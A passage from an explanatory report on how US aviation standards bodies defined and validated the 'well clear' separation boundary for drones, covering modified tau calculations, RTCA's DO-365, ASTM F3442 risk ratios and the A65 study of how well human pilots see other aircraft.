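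- Modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds, or the aircraft are already within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- If both aircraft keep their present course and speed, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.

The condition on passing distance is necessary because modified tau does not account for direction. Two fast aircraft can be 30 seconds from their closest approach and on course to pass 2 miles apart.

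Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, 2 nautical miles apart, with a closing speed of 300 knots. The distance modification of 4,000 feet is 0.658 nautical miles, so modified tau is (2² − 0.658²) ÷ (2 × 300) = 0.00594 hours, or about 21 seconds, which is below the 35-second threshold. The predicted passing distance and the difference in altitude are both zero, so all the conditions hold and the drone has lost well clear.

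To find where the loss began, set modified tau to 35 seconds and solve for the distance:

(r² − 0.658²) ÷ (300r) = 35 ÷ 3,600

r² − 2.917r − 0.433 = 0

r ≈ 3.06

The boundary therefore lies about 3.1 nautical miles (18,600 feet) ahead, more than twice as far as the front of the 2011 contour and about half the average distance in Ott's experiment. The distance increases with closing speed, from only 0.8 nautical miles for an aircraft catching up from behind at 30 knots to about 4.9 at 500 knots. Johnson and colleagues concluded from simulated traffic that a drone's sensors must reach at least 4 to 5 nautical miles ahead to detect aircraft before a loss of well clear, and farther to allow time for deciding what to do and turning.

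The test can register a loss of well clear after two aircraft have passed each other, for example if one climbs or descends to the other's altitude while still within 4,000 feet. Johnson and colleagues found such cases in their simulations and warned that they might prompt a drone's operator to make a pointless avoidance manoeuvre.

### Tuning the candidates to 1.5%

By 2014 NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force each had their own version of the well clear boundary. The Science and Research Panel, which advised a US government committee on drones, compared the three. It adjusted the NASA and Lincoln Laboratory versions until both had the same unmitigated risk. In simulations with Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, 1.5% of losses of well clear led to a near mid-air collision if nobody reacted.

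The 1.5% figure averages the risk over every way of crossing the boundary, although an aircraft that crosses head-on at the same altitude is more dangerous than one that clips the upper edge. The 2011 contours, by contrast, showed the risk at each position.

The table shows the three definitions that Johnson and colleagues examined. The first two are the panel's tuned candidates, and the third is the Lincoln Laboratory version with the lower vertical limit that the standards committee proposed.

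| Definition | Limit on modified tau | Distance modification and passing distance | Vertical limit | Losses of well clear that led to a near collision | Losses preceded by a TCAS alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 30 seconds | 6,000 feet | 475 feet, or 20 seconds to reaching the same altitude | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | 35 seconds | 4,000 feet | 700 feet | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Standards committee | 35 seconds | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 2.2% | 8.6% |

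The percentages come from a separate NASA simulation. Johnson and colleagues took a day of imagined drone flights, such as cargo deliveries, air taxis and fire monitoring, and ran them against radar records of real traffic from 24 days in 2012. The tuned candidates' results, 1.5% and 1.6%, were very close to the panel's figure. This is useful support for that figure because the simulation used drones' flight characteristics and missions, which the 2011 study lacked. But it included only aircraft with working transponders, so it doesn't test encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

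NASA's wide, flat candidate and Lincoln Laboratory's narrower, taller one both met the 1.5% risk criterion, so the panel needed other grounds for choosing a boundary. One was TCAS alarms. In NASA's slides, an alarm in the other aircraft counted as undesirable if the drone's own system still judged the two to be well clear. This was a problem for the Air Force candidate, whose protected zone was a cone in the horizontal plane. In many head-on and crossing encounters, TCAS sounded before the other aircraft reached the cone.

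The slides also compared how often drones would lose well clear. According to the slides, a larger boundary may be safer, but drones cross it more often, and air traffic controllers may not accept the result. In the 2015 simulation, drones lost well clear about once every 34 flight hours under NASA's definition and once every 37 hours under Lincoln Laboratory's.

### Where the 1.5% came from

Johnson and colleagues report the 1.5% criterion without giving a reason. The closest thing to an explanation is in *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019), a Lincoln Laboratory presentation that looks back at the panel's work. Serres says the panel required the risk of a near collision after a loss of well clear to be below 5%, and that the final definition achieved 2.2%. She calls TCAS alarms in other aircraft "a major driver" of the definition.

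If this is right, the panel would have accepted a considerably smaller boundary on collision risk alone, and much of the extra space was there to prevent TCAS alerts. This still doesn't explain why the panel tuned its candidates to 1.5% rather than 1% or 2%. Serres doesn't say where the 5% requirement came from either. Weibel and colleagues had used the same figure in 2011 because limited computing time kept them from calculating a lower one. The match may be a coincidence, but if the panel took the number from that study, its safety requirement was based on a computing limit.

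The 1.5% measures how much warning space the boundary provides, not how safe drones would be. In NASA's simulation, where nobody reacted, the same 270 near mid-air collisions occurred under all three definitions. A larger boundary only adds harmless crossings to the count, so near collisions make up a smaller percentage of the total.

Those 270 near collisions happened over about 618,000 simulated flight hours, or roughly one every 2,300 hours. Getting from that rate to a target level of safety takes at least two more numbers: how often the drone's avoidance system and the other pilot both fail to prevent a near collision, and how often a near collision becomes a real one. Weibel and colleagues had recommended working through this whole calculation before choosing the acceptable risk at the boundary. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Serres derives the panel's figure this way.

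### The same encounter at 500 feet

The choice of vertical limit matters most in a very common situation, when one aircraft flies level 500 feet above another. If the same two aircraft close head-on at 300 knots, but with the drone 500 feet above the other aircraft, the horizontal calculation doesn't change. Under Lincoln Laboratory's 700-foot limit, the drone loses well clear when the other aircraft is about 3.1 nautical miles ahead. Under the 450-foot limit, it stays well clear even when the other aircraft passes directly beneath it.

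NASA's candidate also allows this encounter as long as both aircraft stay level. But if they were converging vertically at more than 1,500 feet per minute, they would be less than 20 seconds from the same altitude, and the drone would lose well clear while they were still 500 feet apart. The 450-foot version doesn't account for vertical speed, so it counts a loss only once the gap has shrunk to 450 feet.

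In US airspace, 500 feet is the normal legal separation between aircraft flying by sight and aircraft flying on instruments, so the standards committee lowered the well-clear limit to 450 feet to stop routine traffic from counting as a violation. In NASA's simulation, this reduced losses of well clear from 16,867 to 11,938. It also brought the boundary inside the 600 feet at which TCAS reacts, so the share of losses preceded by a TCAS alarm rose from 0.9% to 8.6%.

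## How the standards committee agreed on the numbers, 2014 to 2017

Special Committee 228 of RTCA, a private non-profit organisation that writes technical standards for aviation, developed the 450-foot version of "well clear". RTCA has no regulatory power, so the committee's standard binds nobody until the FAA adopts it. The scope of RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) recommends compliance as one way of assuring that equipment works, and leaves any regulatory use to government agencies. The FAA adopted the standard in October 2017, five months after RTCA published the first edition, according to Chen, Gill and colleagues in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*. It issued two technical standard orders, one for detect and avoid systems and one for their radars.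 To get FAA approval under such an order, a manufacturer has to show that its equipment meets the order.

Special Committee 228 had nearly 500 members from government and industry when its first draft came out, according to UAS Vision's *First Interim Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid Released*. Universities also took part, NASA and Lincoln Laboratory supplied much of the research, and the airline pilots' union was represented on the committee. RTCA's web page for the committee, *SC-228, Minimum Performance Standards for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, lists two co-chairs, both from companies, and an FAA official as the government's representative.

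In 2004, an earlier RTCA committee began work on broad standards for drones, but it disbanded after making too little progress. Special Committee 228 took on a narrower job. Its first standard would cover larger civil drones flying to and from the controlled airspace above 18,000 feet, and would leave out small drones and busy airports.

### From 700 feet to 450

The committee first announced the Lincoln Laboratory candidate, with its 700-foot vertical limit, as its definition. Inside GNSS's *RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules* reported that the committee chose it because it minimised TCAS alarms better than the other models considered. Some members still had concerns about how the definition would work in daily operations, and the working group planned to discuss them further.

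After comments from its own members and the FAA, the committee lowered the limit to 450 feet, just below the 500 feet that controllers already accept between some aircraft. Johnson and colleagues note that the new boundary was close to one that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had proposed for military drones (half a nautical mile horizontally and 500 feet vertically).

The research panel had tuned the 700-foot version of the definition to its 1.5% risk criterion, so the criterion no longer described the version the committee had chosen. In Johnson and colleagues' simulation, the risk at 450 feet was 2.2%. Serres gives the same figure for the definition in the published standard. Her slide does not state which vertical limit the figure refers to, but the match suggests 450 feet.

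The committee could have widened the horizontal limits to bring the risk back to 1.5% but chose not to. This is defensible, since the lower limit added no near collisions and 2.2% is still well below the panel's 5% requirement. However, it suggests that the 1.5% figure served mainly to make rival candidates comparable, since the committee gave it up after picking one.

### The pilots' union and collision avoidance

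The committee struggled more with what a drone should do after losing well clear. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a long-standing member, objected that a key white paper dealt only with self-separation. "That is not something ALPA will agree to," its safety specialist Bridger Newman told the meeting. The union wanted drones to carry technology that provides effectively the same safety margin as TCAS. Its national safety coordinator, Sean Cassidy, credited TCAS with a spectacular safety record after years of work on its algorithms. He argued that to keep this level of safety, both airliners and the other aircraft sharing their airspace would need such technology.

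Jim Williams, who ran the FAA's drone integration office and was the agency's lead representative on the committee, replied that existing rules already determine which aircraft must carry TCAS. A drone that met the criteria would have to carry it, but the FAA did not plan to extend the requirement to all drones. This treats drones like other aircraft, since many light aircraft legally fly without TCAS. But a light aircraft has a pilot who can look out of the window and swerve at the last moment, and a drone's software has to replace that ability too.

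The drone committee also faced a procedural difficulty because another RTCA committee, Special Committee 147, was responsible for the TCAS standards. One expert, who spoke to Inside GNSS anonymously, warned that the drone committee could produce conflicting standards that the FAA would never adopt if it worked alone. Working through the TCAS committee could also avoid repeating the international coordination that lets aircraft with TCAS fly between countries. Williams called the white paper's wording "unfortunate", and the committee's co-chair George Ligler promised to clear up the confusion.

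The published standard has two main classes of equipment. Class 1 helps the pilot remain well clear of other aircraft and regain that separation if it is lost. Class 2 adds TCAS. The union therefore did not get the universal requirement it had asked for, although the FAA could still require Class 2 for particular operations.

### Guidance that does not contradict TCAS

Even a drone without TCAS will encounter airliners that have it. Suppose an airliner is slightly below a drone and closing fast. TCAS instructs the airliner's pilot to climb, while the drone's software, which has no information about that instruction, suggests a descent. Each instruction might be reasonable by itself, but together they steer the aircraft towards each other.

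The committee's solution was a "collision avoidance region" around the drone. While another aircraft is inside it, the drone's system must not give vertical guidance that could conflict with a TCAS alarm, though it can still suggest a turn. The region has to be large enough to contain every situation in which TCAS would sound, but if it is too large, it rules out safe and useful climbs and descents.

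Thipphavong, Cone and colleagues (2016), in *SC-228 Defining the Collision Avoidance Region for DAA Systems*, compared three candidates. They took the largest thresholds that TCAS uses and added 15 seconds for the reactions of pilots and of TCAS's altitude tracking. All three candidates required a modified tau below 50 seconds, with a distance modification of 1.1 nautical miles. They differed in how they combined two vertical conditions, less than 50 seconds until the aircraft reach the same altitude and a vertical gap of less than 800 feet:

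- The first candidate required both conditions, and used the gap predicted for the moment of closest approach.
- The second required either condition, with the same predicted gap.
- The third required either condition, but used the current gap.

The researchers then simulated every combination of a list of speeds, headings, climb rates and offsets, about 1.3 million pairs. Neither aircraft manoeuvred. Two of the settings, the drone's assumed turn rate and climb rate, affected only the guidance it would have received, so there were about 136,000 different pairs of flight paths, each run ten times.

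| Result | Both conditions | Either, predicted gap | Either, current gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS alarms that came before entry into the region | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| TCAS alarms with no entry into the region | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Entries into the region with no TCAS alarm | 65.5% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Drone warnings that came before entry into the region | 78.9% | 63.2% | 94.7% |

The first candidate failed in a common situation, when two aircraft fly level 500 feet apart vertically. They will never reach the same altitude, so the time condition is never met, but TCAS can still sound an alarm because it reacts to vertical gaps below 600 feet. The other two candidates caught every alarm. The third was better for the drone's pilot because it usually gave a warning while both turns and vertical manoeuvres were still available. The committee accepted the third candidate in 2016, after TCAS experts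 at Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE had agreed with the findings.

In the earlier example, a drone flies 500 feet above an aircraft that approaches head-on at 300 knots. The drone never loses well clear under the 450-foot limit, but the other aircraft does enter the collision avoidance region, about 4.4 nautical miles ahead. The region deals with part of the problem the committee created by lowering the limit from 700 feet. TCAS may still sound an alert in the other aircraft, but the drone's software will not work against it.

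The aim was to find any situation in which the two systems could contradict each other. A grid of combinations suited this better than a realistic encounter model, which would have produced few of the unusual situations. The percentages therefore describe the grid and can't be read as frequencies in real airspace. Thipphavong and colleagues also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. A drone with a noisy altitude reading could calculate that an airliner is outside the region when it is inside.

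### What DO-365 requires

The committee released an interim standard for testing and planned to finish the final one in 2016. Approval was on the agenda in October 2016, for a one-hour meeting on 14 November (Federal Register, 2016), and again in December. RTCA published the final standard, DO-365, on 31 May 2017. According to Fern and Roberts, its requirements cover the well clear threshold, detection, tracking, alerts, guidance and displays.

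A drone under the 2017 standard can fly at up to 200 knots and carries three kinds of sensor. The first is a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast. The second sends signals to other aircraft's transponders and works out their positions from the replies. The third is a powerful radar, which the drone needs to detect aircraft that have no transponder.

Chen and colleagues describe the three levels of alert in the reference software that the committee used to validate the standard.

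| Alert | Situation | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | The other aircraft is mainly between 450 and 700 feet above or below | Avoids climbing or descending |
| Corrective | The software predicts a loss of well clear, with time to spare | Agrees a manoeuvre with the controller, then carries it out |
| Warning | A loss of well clear is imminent | Manoeuvres immediately, without having to consult the controller |

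The old 700-foot limit remains here only as a warning threshold. An aircraft 600 feet above the drone no longer counts as a violation, but the pilot still learns that it is there and that climbing would be a bad idea.

The software suggests safe headings and altitudes, and the pilot on the ground chooses among them, so the standard has to allow for human delay. NASA ran experiments in which pilots responded to simulated traffic, and measured how long they took and how many predicted losses of well clear actually occurred. In Lincoln Laboratory's model, built from such experiments, a pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to notice an alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to agree on it with the controller and 3 seconds to enter the command. If a corrective alert comes 60 seconds before the predicted loss, as in one of the early safety simulations, the drone begins to turn with about 41 seconds left.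 If a warning comes 30 seconds before, about 22 seconds are left, because the pilot skips the call to the controller.

### The concerns that the committee wrote down

Unusually for a standard, DO-365 includes committee members' doubts in its scope statement, and they were still there in the 2022 edition. Some members doubted that equipment without an explicit collision avoidance function was safe enough, which was the pilots' union's objection. Others asked how the system compared with a human pilot looking out of the window, whether the new definition of well clear was usable, and what would follow from replacing collision avoidance with the idea of regaining well clear.

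Another concern was that the committee wrote the requirements without a formal safety analysis to guide it. It had also never set a top-level performance requirement, such as a maximum number of collisions per million flight hours, from which it could derive the detailed ones.

Engineers can trace the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for airliner systems back to a total accident rate. DO-365 gives detailed figures for radar range, tracking error and alert times, but no total that they add up to. If a manufacturer proposes a radar with 10% less range, engineers can use the standard to determine that the radar fails the requirement, but not how much danger the shortfall adds or whether a better alerting system could make up for it.

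While the committee was still writing, the FAA responded by setting up an internal Safety Risk Management Panel to work out under what conditions Class 1 or Class 2 equipment would be sufficient. The FAA uses the panel's analysis to decide what equipment a drone must carry and what other precautions its operator must take, and the committee expects the FAA to update the analysis as systems and airspace change. This leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the regulator, which is arguably where it belongs, but it also means the committee fixed the requirements before anyone had settled what level of safety they should achieve.

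### The 2022 safety analysis

By 2021 the committee had finished a second phase, which extended the standard to airport areas and ground-based radars. To help the FAA assess the result, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, simulated at least a million encounters for each combination of drone and equipment. They modeled sensor errors, pilot delays and radio link interruptions. They tested the minimum performance the standard allows, so a typical system should do better. They also left out any collision avoidance system on the other aircraft, which makes the results more pessimistic. However, they assumed that all the equipment was working and left failures to a separate assessment by MITRE.

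The table gives approximate risk ratios for three types of drone with Class 1 equipment, a ground radar and both kinds of transponder-based sensor. The first column of results is for encounters away from airports in which a controller is involved.

| Type of drone | Top speed | Fastest climb, feet per minute | Risk ratio away from airports | Risk ratio near airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude, long-endurance | 291 knots | 2,500 | 0.1 | Mostly below 0.1 |
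| Medium-altitude, long-endurance | 200 knots | 1,500 | 0.2 | Mostly below 0.1 |
| Low-performance | 110 knots | 500 | Nearly 0.4 | Below 0.25 |

The system prevents about nine in ten near mid-air collisions for the most agile drone, but only about six in ten for the least agile. All three drones comply with the same standard, so a single set of equipment requirements produces quite different levels of safety. A top-level requirement would have revealed this difference early on.

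Away from airports, most of the remaining risk came from near collisions that the system itself induced. Serres and colleagues suggested that this was partly because controllers had already kept most of these aircraft apart, leaving few near collisions to prevent and many harmless encounters that a manoeuvre could turn into near collisions. They also suspected the tracking software, which combines the sensors' data. In some runs with an onboard radar, adding another source of position data increased the risk, apparently because the estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed jumped when the software switched between sources. They warned that many of the results "may not meet required risk ratios even using the most accurate sensors".

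The analysis also bears on the pilots' union's demand. Adding TCAS to the drone generally improved results for the two faster types and worsened them for the slowest. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend, and a drone that climbs at 500 feet per minute gains only about 200 feet in 25 seconds. The union had a good case for large drones, but requiring TCAS on all of them might have made slow drones more dangerous.

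These figures come from simulations that used the later edition, so they don't measure how well the 2017 text works. Serres and colleagues cite a first-phase study that found a risk ratio of about 0.10 for the medium-altitude drone with a controller involved and about 0.30 without one.

### An agreed event without an agreed rate

The committee defined an event that any laboratory can recognise in a simulation or a flight test. Before 2014, NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force could each report how often a drone lost well clear and mean different things by it. The committee was willing to change a number when it clashed with how controllers work, and it checked its guidance against TCAS before publishing. The standard itself includes the main objections to it.

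The committee left open how often a drone may fail to stay well clear of other aircraft or come close to a collision, so engineers sometimes judged their results against earlier ones. In the first phase, simulated 5-second interruptions of the radio link had raised the number of near mid-air collisions from 695 to 875, about 25%, and the assessors had considered this acceptable. Serres and colleagues therefore used a 25% increase as a rough threshold when they tested interruptions near airports. The requirement that interruptions last at most 3 seconds met this threshold. This kept the second phase consistent with the first, but a 25% increase can be trivial or serious depending on the initial risk.

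The standard also left out most drones. The radar it required weighed more than 50 pounds, according to Serres, and many aircraft were too small to carry one or too cheap to justify it. In its plans for a third phase, RTCA (2026) still lists smaller drones among the uses the standard does not yet cover.

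## New numbers for smaller drones, and a check against human pilots, 2017 to 2026

After 2017, committees at RTCA and ASTM adopted smaller boundaries for smaller drones and for aircraft without transponders, so the same legal phrase acquired several numerical definitions.

### A smaller boundary for aircraft without transponders

The 2017 boundary was large mainly to prevent TCAS alarms, but Chen and colleagues point out that aircraft without transponders can't set them off. These are also the aircraft that a drone needs its own radar to detect.

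Suppose a drone flying at 100 knots approaches a light aircraft head-on, the light aircraft is flying at 170 knots, and the drone's pilot needs 60 seconds of warning before a loss of well clear. The two aircraft close 4.5 nautical miles in that minute. The 2017 definition puts the well-clear boundary 2.8 nautical miles from the drone, so the radar needs a range of 7.3 nautical miles. If the boundary is 2,200 feet from the drone, a range of 4.9 nautical miles is enough.

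In an earlier study, NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and the company Adaptive Aerospace had proposed four smaller definitions for this traffic, all of which kept the vertical limit of 450 feet. Chen and colleagues compared them with the 2017 definition by simulating a million encounters between a small, slow drone and an aircraft without a transponder. The drones came from NASA's imagined missions and flew at 40 to 100 knots, and the other aircraft came from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model. When the software raised an alert, a simulated pilot responded after the usual delays, and only by turning, because onboard sensors measure the height of aircraft without transponders poorly.

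| Definition | Horizontal limit | Limit on modified tau | Losses of well clear that lead to a near collision if nobody reacts | Losses of well clear with the system, as a share of those without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 2,000 feet | 15 seconds | 5% | 0.10 |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 feet | None | 5% | 0.09 |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 feet | 15 seconds | 7% | 0.12 |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 feet | 25 seconds | 3.5–4% | 0.12 |
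| 2017 standard | 4,000 feet | 35 seconds | 2.2% | 0.12 |

The last column uses each row's own definition, so the event the drones were avoiding differs from row to row. The risk ratio for near mid-air collisions is a fairer comparison because that event is the same in every row. It was small for all five definitions, with no statistically significant difference between them, even though the 2017 boundary is much larger.

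Chen and colleagues attribute this to late manoeuvres. Most of the remaining risk came from encounters in which one aircraft independently turned, climbed or descended within 30 seconds of the closest approach. A larger boundary gives more warning of an aircraft that flies as predicted, but doesn't help much with one that changes course late.

The definitions did differ in the radar range they required. When the researchers limited the drone's view to 2 nautical miles, the near-collision ratio barely changed for the first three candidates but rose sharply for the fourth and for the 2017 definition. With the two largest boundaries, the drone sometimes detected the other aircraft only after losing well clear. The time limit was the main reason for the longer range but brought no measurable safety benefit. RTCA's committee therefore chose the second candidate, which is simply a cylinder extending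 2,200 feet to each side and 450 feet above and below. It applies to large drones as well as small ones when the other aircraft has no transponder.

Without the time limit, the alerting software still warns the pilot of a predicted loss before the other aircraft is within 2,200 feet. However, the loss itself is now more serious. In the head-on example, the other aircraft crosses the new boundary less than 5 seconds before the two would meet, compared with about 37 seconds under the 2017 definition.

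The main comparison assumed perfect sensors that could see in every direction. In a second set of a million encounters, with larger drones, the researchers used the field of view of the 2017 radar, which covers 110 degrees to each side of the nose. The near-collision ratios were about five times those for the small drones, mostly because the radar missed aircraft catching up from behind. This blind spot affected the ratios far more than the choice between the candidates did. Slow drones were affected most, since more traffic overtakes them. Chen and colleagues also cite a MITRE study that included sensor errors and found a ratio of 0.22 for a similar group of slow drones, compared with 0.15 in Chen and colleagues' error-free simulation.

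### 2,000 by 250 feet for small drones

Small drones that inspect power lines or deliver parcels usually stay within 400 feet of the ground. A vertical limit of 450 feet is awkward at that height, because a drone at 400 feet would no longer be well clear of any aircraft passing overhead below 850 feet, and it has little room to descend. With a limit of 250 feet, this would happen only if the other aircraft were below 650 feet.

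In 2018 researchers at Lincoln Laboratory recommended a boundary of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically for small drones. Like their colleagues in 2011, they based it on the unmitigated risk of collision. It has no time-based threshold, which suits drones that fly slowly and carry short-range sensors. ASTM then used this boundary in its standard F3442.

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the current edition of F3442, applies to smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft in lower-risk airspace, typically below about 1,200 feet. The previous edition (ASTM, 2023) set thresholds for the system's safety performance without prescribing its design, whereas RTCA specified equipment in detail.

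These thresholds are risk ratios, a measure engineers first used for TCAS. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) reports that the limits for aircraft without transponders are 0.50 for loss of well clear and 0.30 for near mid-air collision.

A manufacturer can meet the limits in different ways. Companies have built sensors that use cameras, microphones or radar, on the drone or on the ground. A drone that turns quickly needs less detection range to pass than one that turns slowly. A standard that required a particular radar would rule out some of these combinations even if they were equally safe.

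F3442 therefore has the kind of top-level requirement that some members of RTCA's committee had found missing from DO-365. But it limits the proportion of near collisions that remain, so their number still depends on the traffic. A system with a ratio of 0.30 would pass both where it cut near collisions from 10 to 3 per million flight hours and where it cut them from 100 to 30.

### How often pilots see other aircraft

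A natural minimum is that a drone should avoid other aircraft at least as well as a human pilot does, which raises the question of whether the limits of 0.50 and 0.30 are strict enough. In a project called A65, the FAA paid ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones, to measure how well human pilots avoid other aircraft. Researchers at Mississippi State University ran the flights with student pilots from Delta State University.

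They combined their results with those from an earlier project, which Amerson, Ryker and colleagues (2023) reported in *Validation of Low Altitude Detect and Avoid Standards*. The two projects tested 137 pilots in total. The 78 in the new flights were 22 years old on average, and half had flown no more than 180 hours in single-engine aircraft. About 13% were certified instructors.

Each pilot flew a set route in a light aircraft, wearing glasses that recorded eye movements, and called out any traffic. The researchers did not explain the real purpose of the flight until afterwards. Another aircraft crossed the route several times, about 500 feet higher or lower for safety, while a safety pilot in the next seat watched both aircraft on a display. The other aircraft was a Cessna 172, a Bell 206 helicopter or a remotely piloted model of a Piper Cub with an 18-foot wingspan.

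| Other aircraft | Type of encounter | Seen | Average distance when seen, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna | Pilot overtakes it | 55 of 60 | 1.35 |
| Helicopter | Pilot overtakes it | 15 of 33 | 0.77 |
| Helicopter | Head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 |
| Helicopter | Crosses from the left | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Helicopter | Crosses from the right | 4 of 11 | 1.02 |
| Drone | Pilot overtakes it | 22 of 50 | 0.34 |

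The pilots saw the other aircraft in 110 of these 189 encounters, or 58%. ASSURE's report gives a lower overall figure of 43%. This matches the combined data from both projects, excluding the drone flights, in which pilots saw 186 of 431 aircraft. The 431 include 298 crossing encounters from the earlier project. The count leaves out sightings closer than 0.3 nautical miles, where the researchers' formula for visual detection may not hold.

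The average hides large differences between encounters. Pilots saw nearly every Cessna, partly because they overtook it slowly and had a long time to look. They missed three-quarters of the helicopters that approached head-on, when the closing speed was higher and the helicopter looked smaller. They also missed more helicopters from the right, probably because the pilot sits on the left and the nose and instrument panel block much of the view. In 28 of the 46 encounters in which a pilot missed the helicopter, the two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and only the planned difference in altitude kept them apart.

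These flights differed somewhat from normal ones. Of the 78 pilots, 41 said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual, although they were no more likely to see it. After meeting the helicopter several times, some had begun to predict where it would appear. But some pilots found that the glasses or the safety pilot restricted their view, and students may be worse at spotting traffic than experienced pilots. It is hard to tell which way these effects would shift the overall result.

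In the eye-tracking data, experience does seem to make a difference. Pilots with more flying hours tended to scan a wider area of the cockpit, move their eyes more often and fix their gaze on one point for less time than pilots with few hours. Much of this evidence is gaze maps for individual pilots, and the groups overlap considerably. The researchers did not use the scanning patterns to calculate the risk ratios.

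### From sightings to risk ratios

The flights showed whether pilots saw the other aircraft, but nobody tested how well they avoided it. To get from sightings to risk ratios, the researchers used a formula from 1991 for the rate at which a pilot is likely to notice an aircraft:

rate of noticing = β × (A ÷ r²) × haze factor

*A* is the area that the other aircraft presents to the pilot, *r* is its distance, and β measures how good the pilot's lookout is. The haze factor reduces the rate at long range. An aircraft is four times as noticeable at half the distance, because the rate is divided by the square of the distance. The researchers set the model Cub's area at 36% of the Cessna's, so, haze aside, the Cub is as noticeable as the Cessna when it is at 60% of the Cessna's distance.

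*Q* is everything in the formula except β, added up over an encounter, and it measures the pilot's total opportunity to see the other aircraft. The chance that the pilot notices it is 1 − e^(−β*Q*). The researchers calculated *Q* for each flight and found the β that best fitted the sightings. Their recommended value was 2,859, give or take 486. The estimate was 1,831 for the Cessna encounters and 4,081 for the crossings in the earlier project. Pilots saw the Cessna most often, even though its encounters had the lowest β, because the slow overtaking gave them so much opportunity to see it.

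The researchers then simulated encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's model. In their standard case, a pilot who notices the other aircraft waits 12 seconds, then turns at an ordinary rate of one full circle every two minutes. They also tried shorter delays, sharper turns and other values of β. The table shows results for two Cessnas.

| Who avoids | Lookout (β) | Turn rate | Delay | Ratio for loss of well clear | Ratio for near collision |
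|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot | 2,859 | Standard | 12 seconds | 0.817 | 0.775 |
| Both pilots | 2,859 | Standard | 12 seconds | 0.650 | 0.584 |
| Both pilots | 2,859 | Standard | 3 seconds | 0.596 | 0.331 |
| Both pilots | 2,859 | Three times standard | 6 seconds | 0.481 | 0.297 |
| Both pilots | 4,081 | Standard | 6 seconds | 0.529 | 0.309 |
| ASTM's limits for a drone | | | | 0.50 | 0.30 |

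One pilot alone prevents fewer than a quarter of near collisions in the standard case. With two pilots looking, a near collision usually happens only if both fail. If their failures were independent, the ratio would be 0.775 × 0.775, or about 0.60, which is close to the simulated 0.584.

ASSURE compares drones with the pair of pilots rather than with a single pilot. This is reasonable because people in crewed aircraft usually can't see a small drone. When a drone replaces one of the two aircraft, the remaining pilot loses most of their chance to prevent a collision, and the drone has to make up for it.

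### Choosing the human baseline

In the standard case, the two simulated pilots had a ratio of 0.584, which is worse than the limit of 0.30 that ASTM sets for a drone. A drone that just meets that limit would have about half as many near collisions. The pilots came close to ASTM's limits only when the researchers assumed quicker reactions, sharper turns or a better lookout.

ASSURE defends the limits by arguing that a standard should "err on the side of increased safety" without becoming impossible to meet. It chose the Cessna because pilots saw it most easily, which raises the human performance that drones must match. It cites the two favourable cases in the table as support for the limits of 0.50 and 0.30. The ratios were 0.481 and 0.297 in one case and 0.529 and 0.309 in the other. ASSURE acknowledges that turning at three times the standard rate would be excessive for normal traffic avoidance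 and more typical of an emergency.

The direction of this argument is sensible. If the baseline overstates how safely human pilots fly, a drone that matches it is safer than most of them. A regulator that used the standard case instead could allow drones nearly twice as many near collisions and still call them as safe as human pilots.

The check against human pilots is much weaker as a validation of the particular numbers. The flights did not measure how long pilots wait before turning or how sharply they turn, and the results depend heavily on what is assumed for both. With the recommended β, the near-collision ratio for two Cessnas ranges from 0.247 to 0.584 across 16 combinations of turn and delay, and only 3 of them meet both of ASTM's limits. In its summary, ASSURE nevertheless describes the results as in line with the limits for most of the range of β, which included values of 8,500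 and 17,000, far above any estimate from the flights.

The simulations also seem to rest on very few near collisions. ASSURE states that these results come from a set of 10,000 encounters, but every near-collision ratio in its main table is a multiple of 1/320 after rounding. Its smaller set of 100 encounters would produce this pattern, because 32 of those ended in a near collision without avoidance and the researchers ran each one ten times. The stated total of 224,000 simulated encounters also fits the smaller set. If the results do come from that set, a single encounter can shift the ratio by about 0.03, and the simulations can't distinguish 0.297 from 0.331.

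The study gives good evidence that pilots often miss other aircraft, and that a drone limited to 0.50 and 0.30 would probably do better than two ordinary student pilots. But "as safe as a human" doesn't correspond to one number until somebody specifies which humans, in which aircraft, and how quickly they react. To test a limit fairly, researchers would have to settle those details before comparing their results with the limit.

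ASTM may still change the limits. Under its plan for the next edition, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, the committee will review A65 and several other studies and update the requirements if necessary. It also plans guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of loss of well clear and of the event used as a proxy for a collision, so the fixed distances may matter less in future. The FAA is sponsoring a separate project to validate the definition of well clear for small drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Unifly completes FAA ASSURE A68 detect-and-avoid research work*.

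ASTM's planned *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements* covers drones that rely on other aircraft's transponders and position broadcasts. The plan allows for separate risk criteria for low-, medium- and high-risk operations, which may differ from the ratios in F3442.

### Part 108 and the duty to give way

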